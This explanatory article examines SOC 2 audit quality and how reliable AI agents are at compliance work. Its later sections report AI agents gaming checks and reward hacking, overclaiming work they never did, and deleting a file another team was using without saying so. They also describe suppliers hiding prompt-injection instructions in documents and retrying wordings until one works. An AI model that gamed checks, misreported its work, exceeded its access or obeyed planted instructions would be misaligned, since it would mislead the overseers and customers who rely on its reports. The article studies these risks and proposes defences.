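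A reviewer has to compare files to spot copying, and comparing five helps a lot if copying is common. If half of a firm's reports are copies of one template and the reviewer picks five at random from a large number, there is an 81% chance of getting at least two copies. If only a tenth are copies, the chance falls to 8%. Reviewing five files should catch a firm that does what Deepdelver describes, but could easily miss one that copies reports only for the clients that pay least.

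A firm that fails a review may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to check its finished audits. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the people leading reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, and specialists will recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions.

However, firms in the programme have a review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that passed in early 2026 may not face the new checks until 2029. Firms outside the programme won't face them at all. In its notice about the anonymous allegations, the AICPA raises the possibility that some of the auditors involved never enrolled or have no licence.

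Two further proposals are less developed. The AICPA is considering a SOC Quality Center, which would give participating firms a badge. According to Journal of Accountancy, it has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January. The changes may improve what auditors look for but won't affect who pays them.

### Whether low prices are the deeper problem

Some critics see the alleged misconduct at Delve as a symptom of wider problems in the SOC 2 industry. A company usually buys a SOC 2 report to close a sale, while the business that reads the report bears much of the risk if it is wrong. compliancehub.wiki argues that this encourages the kind of conduct alleged at Delve, and that $6,000 can't pay for a legitimate audit. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* blames an industry that has turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise", but notes that the allegations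 are unverified.

A low fee limits how much time an auditor can spend testing. Suppose an auditor charges $200 an hour and has to test 50 controls. Even if planning and writing the report take no time, a $4,000 fee pays for 20 hours, or 24 minutes per control, while a $12,000 fee pays for 72 minutes per control. In 24 minutes, an auditor can confirm that a cloud setting is correct, but would struggle to choose a sample of former employees, match each one to a ticket and ask why some accounts stayed open.

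If a software platform presents complete and reliable records, the auditor may need only a few minutes for many controls and can spend the rest of the time on the difficult ones. The Code allows the auditor to charge less when software saves time in this way. A low fee is therefore a warning sign rather than proof of a bad audit, and it matters less if the auditor has checked that the platform's records are complete.

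The accountants who warn about cheap audits also compete with the firms that sell them. The critics quoted in the February article work for established firms such as EisnerAmper, Schellman and Baker Tilly, and one of them complains of "intense fee pressures". Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) likewise comes from a firm that sells audits. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, and O'Brien's complaint about identical reports came before Deepdelver's figures. But a start-up with ten employees can reasonably object to paying the same as a company with a thousand.

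Businesses that ask for SOC 2 reports are partly responsible. In Deepdelver's experience, quite a few large companies never looked at the report or the trust page. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, which Deepdelver's company couldn't honestly provide, and several deals fell through. Journal of Accountancy advises companies to check an audit firm's size, qualifications and peer review results before hiring it. A start-up in a hurry has little reason to do this if its customers will accept any report, so the businesses handing over their data would do well to ask for the same information.

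## How reliable AI agents are at compliance work

An auditor with 24 minutes for each control has to take much of the platform's evidence on trust, so it matters how often AI agents get that evidence wrong. Comp AI doesn't seem to have published an accuracy figure for its agents. Dina lists the jobs the company gives them, from writing policies to assessing suppliers, but reports no error rate for any of those jobs. Comp AI's April statement gives the number of exceptions that auditors found, but that number doesn't show how many failures the agents had already caught or how many the agents and auditors both missed.

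Researchers have tested language models on similar work. None of them tested Comp AI's product, so their results mainly show which tasks are hard.

### Judging policies and evidence

Models do fairly well at deciding whether a written policy covers a control. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) describe a system that searches an organisation's policies for relevant passages and then labels each control as fully, partly or not covered. They tested it on 1,007 controls from the US government's NIST catalogue, using the policies of two real organisations. Its F1 score, which falls when the system assigns wrong labels or misses cases it should have found, was 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for the other.

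Human experts don't fully agree on these labels either. Two security researchers separately labelled every control, and their agreement was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether coverage was full or partial, for example when a policy required a review without specifying who should do it. That distinction matters to a company preparing for an audit, and it came up often. The policies fully covered only 11% of the controls at one organisation and 13% at the other.

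Small models that run on an ordinary computer do worse. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with professional auditors in judging whether three real sets of policies met each of the 93 controls in ISO 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO 27001. The best model, Granite 4.1, agreed with the auditors about 81% of the time in its best set-up. But the auditors had passed 169 of the 279 cases, so a program that always answered "pass" would have agreed with them 61% of the time. On balanced accuracy, which corrects for this by averaging the success rates on passes and failures, that program would score 50%, and Granite scored 75%.

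Some of the mistakes would be hard for a customer to notice. The researchers gave the models the text of each ISO requirement along with the company's policy, and several models mistook the requirement for part of the policy. One reported that a policy covered data masking, which the policy never mentioned. The models' confidence scores didn't help identify mistakes. In the examples Negi and colleagues examined, a model typically gave 90 or 95 to every pass and 30 to every failure, and another gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. A company therefore couldn't save time by having a person check only the low-confidence answers.

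These studies cover only documents. An auditor also has to decide whether the company does what its policies require, and AI agents have done much worse at this. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on a German government security standard. Germany's information security office had written the documents of a fictional manufacturer, along with expert answers for each step. In the last step, the agents judged whether the company met each of 3,497 requirements. The best model, GPT-4.1, got 32% right.

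The experts had answered "yes" to 2,854 of the requirements, so always answering "yes" would have been right 82% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, but "no" was correct for only 97 requirements, so at least 1,537 of its "no" answers were wrong. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find a relevant passage but couldn't distinguish proof that a safeguard existed from a mere mention of it. Some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable if the documents lacked proof, but a customer would still have had to deal with more than 1,500 unnecessary warnings.

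The agents also had trouble with the first step, listing the company's systems. The best model at this found 57% of them. Missing a system is worse than raising a false warning, because nobody will check a server that isn't on the list.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but a fictional company has tidier documents than most real ones. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), based partly on work with the accounting firm PwC Germany, was similarly cautious about even older models and stressed that being right about failures matters most in practice.

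Agents do better on narrow tasks with a clear answer. In *Automating Security Audit Using Large Language Model based Agent* (2025), Chin, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 check the password rules on Windows computers. It flagged violations accurately, though an ordinary program could do the same. The agent in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) is more like Comp AI's browser agent. It used GPT-5 to work through the web pages where people ask data brokers for their personal data, looking for designs that mislead or obstruct them. It completed 81% of the workflows at an average cost of about $0.52 per broker. The researchers recommend using such agents to find likely problems and leaving borderline cases to people.

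### What a 90% catch rate would mean

Suppose a company has 100 controls, 10 of which are failing, and an agent catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound controls. These invented rates give the agent a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, which is better than the small models above (Granite's was 75%).

In one round, the agent catches nine of the ten failing controls. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 90 working controls (four or five), so about a third of its warnings are false. If the company improves until only two controls are failing, the agent will catch 1.8 of them on average and raise 4.9 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings will then be false, even though the agent hasn't changed.

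Running the check daily can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the agent makes new mistakes each day or repeats old ones. The table assumes that nobody fixes a control or silences a warning during the month.

| | One check | 30 daily checks, new mistakes each day | 30 daily checks, same mistakes each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing controls never caught | 1 | Almost none | 1 |
| False alarms | 4.5 | 135 | 135 |
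| Sound controls flagged at least once | 4.5 | About 71 | 4.5 |

If the mistakes are new each day, the agent has only a 1% chance of missing a given failure two days running and a 0.1% chance of missing it three days running. But it would also raise more than 1,600 false alarms a year. At ten minutes each, they would take about 270 hours to investigate, compared with the 200 hours that, according to the Delve post, it took to do the company's compliance work properly. The company could investigate only after two warnings in a row, which would cut false alarms to about one every four or five days but delay the response to real failures by at least a day.

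If the mistakes repeat, employees will look into the same four or five false alarms once and then probably silence them. This takes little time, but nobody will get a warning if one of those controls later fails. The tenth failing control passes every day. After a year it has 365 passes on file, all from the same mistake, and an auditor could easily take them for strong evidence.

Comp AI's generated checks are likely to repeat the same mistakes. The browser agent interprets the page again each time, so its mistakes may vary more. A company can test this by comparing a few weeks of results with what a person sees in the same systems.

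### When an agent reports work it hasn't done

The illustration assumes the agent tries to do the job, but agents sometimes take a shortcut and report success. Researchers call this reward hacking when the shortcut satisfies an automatic check. Such shortcuts differ from the deliberate fabrication alleged at Delve because neither the vendor nor the customer intends them.

The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються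 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

Comp AI's code refers to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the lowest cheating rates, but those models are older than the ones tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the items resemble collecting audit evidence. If the 0.8% rate did apply, an agent doing 100 tasks a day would cheat nearly 300 times a year.

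Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

An agent can also mislead without writing anything false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent reviewing software that truthfully reported it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but had never opened 85 of them. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had evaluated 210 packets of project records, but it had opened only 24 of the 519 files. It missed all three problems the researchers had planted, including a data leak and a backup that had silently stopped working. If an agent reported that it had "reviewed" 60 suppliers, a customer would find it hard to tell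 whether it had skipped some of the records.

Cheating can spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by writing code that produced the wrong answer it expected, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did when they worked in teams and could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat.

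When Vaid added a sentence telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Comp AI's platform has a similar rule: it marks a task as done when its check passes. An agent that writes checks and knows this rule could take the same kind of shortcut. The experiments covered only programming, but Comp AI's generated checks are also programs.

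Catching cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and the team's record almost always labelled the cheat as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A platform could also hide rejected work from other agents, but they would then lose a chance to learn why it was wrong.

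The usual remedy for false reports is to have ordinary code compare the agent's claim with a record the agent can't change. If an agent reports that it reviewed 60 suppliers, the code can count how many suppliers' files the agent opened. Such a check takes little computing power, but somebody has to write one for every kind of claim, and opening a file doesn't prove that the agent understood it.

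Fixed checks can be wrong too. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official programs that check answers in several AI benchmarks. In one benchmark, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In another, 36 of 106 programs gave full marks to an incomplete software fix. Specialists wrote these programs, so a founder who publishes a generated check after one successful test should expect some errors too.

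### When a supplier's document steers the agent

Comp AI's supplier assessments are probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a supplier could hide instructions for the AI in its own text. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a test of this kind of attack on 13 leading models in March 2026. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and at least one succeeded against every model.

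Low success rates don't offer much protection if the attacker can keep trying. In Gray Swan's November contest, attacks worked 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. These rates are only a rough guide, because the contests also collect other kinds of attack, such as attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.3% success rate needs about 230 of them for an even chance of success. Because Comp AI publishes its code, a supplier could run the assessment on its own computers and try different wordings until one worked, and the customer would see only the final version.

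A supplier could also influence a model's assessment without hidden text. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models judge compliance with AI regulation, warns that developers could write their technical documentation to suit the model that assesses it. Companies have always written documents to please human auditors, but with a model they could test a draft many times before submitting it.

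Human approval is the simplest remedy. If a person spends 20 minutes on each of 60 suppliers, the reviews take 20 hours, which removes most of the time saved. If only six suppliers hold sensitive data, checking just those takes two hours. The person has to read the supplier's documents as well as the agent's summary, because a successful attack will make the summary look fine.

Fixed checks can help here too. The model could extract only a few facts, such as the date of the supplier's SOC 2 report, the auditor's name and the number of exceptions, and ordinary code could then calculate the rating. A hidden instruction could still make the model copy a fact wrongly, but a person could check so few facts against the report in a minute. But the rating would ignore anything not on the list, including a serious problem described in an unusual way.

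### When an agent has too much access

An agent that can change settings, rather than only read them, can break something as well as give a wrong answer. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term "excessive agency" for the risk that an AI system has more power to act than its job requires. Dina connects this risk with Carhart's example of an AI agent adopted after an audit.

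An agent with permission to repair cloud settings can cause damage with a fix that is usually right. For example, it should usually close a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open, but if the folder holds the images for the company's public website, closing it will break the site. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

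*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that worked as expected, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

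The safest remedy is read-only access, which Comp AI uses for its AWS scans. It prevents an agent from deleting files, even if the agent follows a faulty plan or a hidden instruction. But someone else then has to make every repair, and QuesTek's year showed how long faults can last when nobody does. Read-only access also doesn't stop an agent from passing on confidential data that it can read.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) proposes supervising agents more closely when their tasks are riskier. An agent could summarise documents without supervision, but a person would review its recommendations for software fixes. An agent's repairs to live systems would need either explicit human approval, as Comp AI's do now, or a check that they follow a set policy.

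Approval takes time, and people may stop reading the requests carefully. If 49 of the last 50 proposed repairs were fine, the employee will be tempted to approve the next one without checking it. The company can make approval more useful by requiring it only for changes that could delete data or interrupt the product, and letting small, reversible repairs go ahead without it.

### Who checks the agent

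In the October opinion article *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, Kashyap (2026) calls for security governance to replace "compliance-driven security theatre". Two weeks later, in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Praneetha Goli, a senior AI engineer at the bank Capital One, wrote that security teams can say what an agent is allowed to do but may not be able to prove what it did (Goli, 2026).

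Detailed records are part of the solution. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing tamper-evident proof of important events, such as whether a person approved an action before the agent carried it out. It advises against recording everything, because the records would fill with sensitive or useless information. It points out that a company can accurately document a control that it designed or applied wrongly. For example, an accurate log of the faulty check in the illustration would still show 365 passes.

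A second AI system can also check the first, but this helps much less if the two share the same weaknesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grades for how independent an audit of an AI agent is. A second agent gets a grade of zero if it uses the same family of models and the same connections to other software, because this is no better than letting the first agent check itself. The grades are based on reasoning about the design rather than an experiment, but simple arithmetic supports them. If a supplier's hidden text fools each of two models 10% of the time and the models fail independently, it will fool both only 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same weakness, it will fool both 10% of the time, as often as it would fool one model alone.

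AI verifiers have also done poorly in tests. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed work that had passed through a chain of other agents. It reported a defect in only about 40% of the cases that had one. When an earlier agent had wrongly flagged sound work, the auditor also reported a defect in 35% of cases for chains built on GPT-4.1 Mini and 75% for chains built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In nearly 8,000 cases where the work was sound and no earlier agent had flagged it, the auditor never reported a defect. It seems to have relied heavily on the earlier agents' reports.

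These were small models, and stronger ones may verify better. A company could also give the verifier the original evidence without the first agent's conclusion, so the verifier has to reach its own. The company would then pay for the work twice, and someone would have to decide between the two conclusions when they differed.

Companies can test an agent directly by planting failures and counting how many it finds. *Veritas* describes a test of this kind, in which the researchers gave their own AI auditor one checking program with a planted defect and one written to be correct. A Comp AI customer could create a harmless test account without multi-factor login and see whether the platform flags it the next day. The customer would need many such tests, because an agent that catches only 74% of failures still has about a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten. To be 95% confident that the agent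 catches at least 90% of failures, the customer would have to plant about 30, and the agent would have to find them all.
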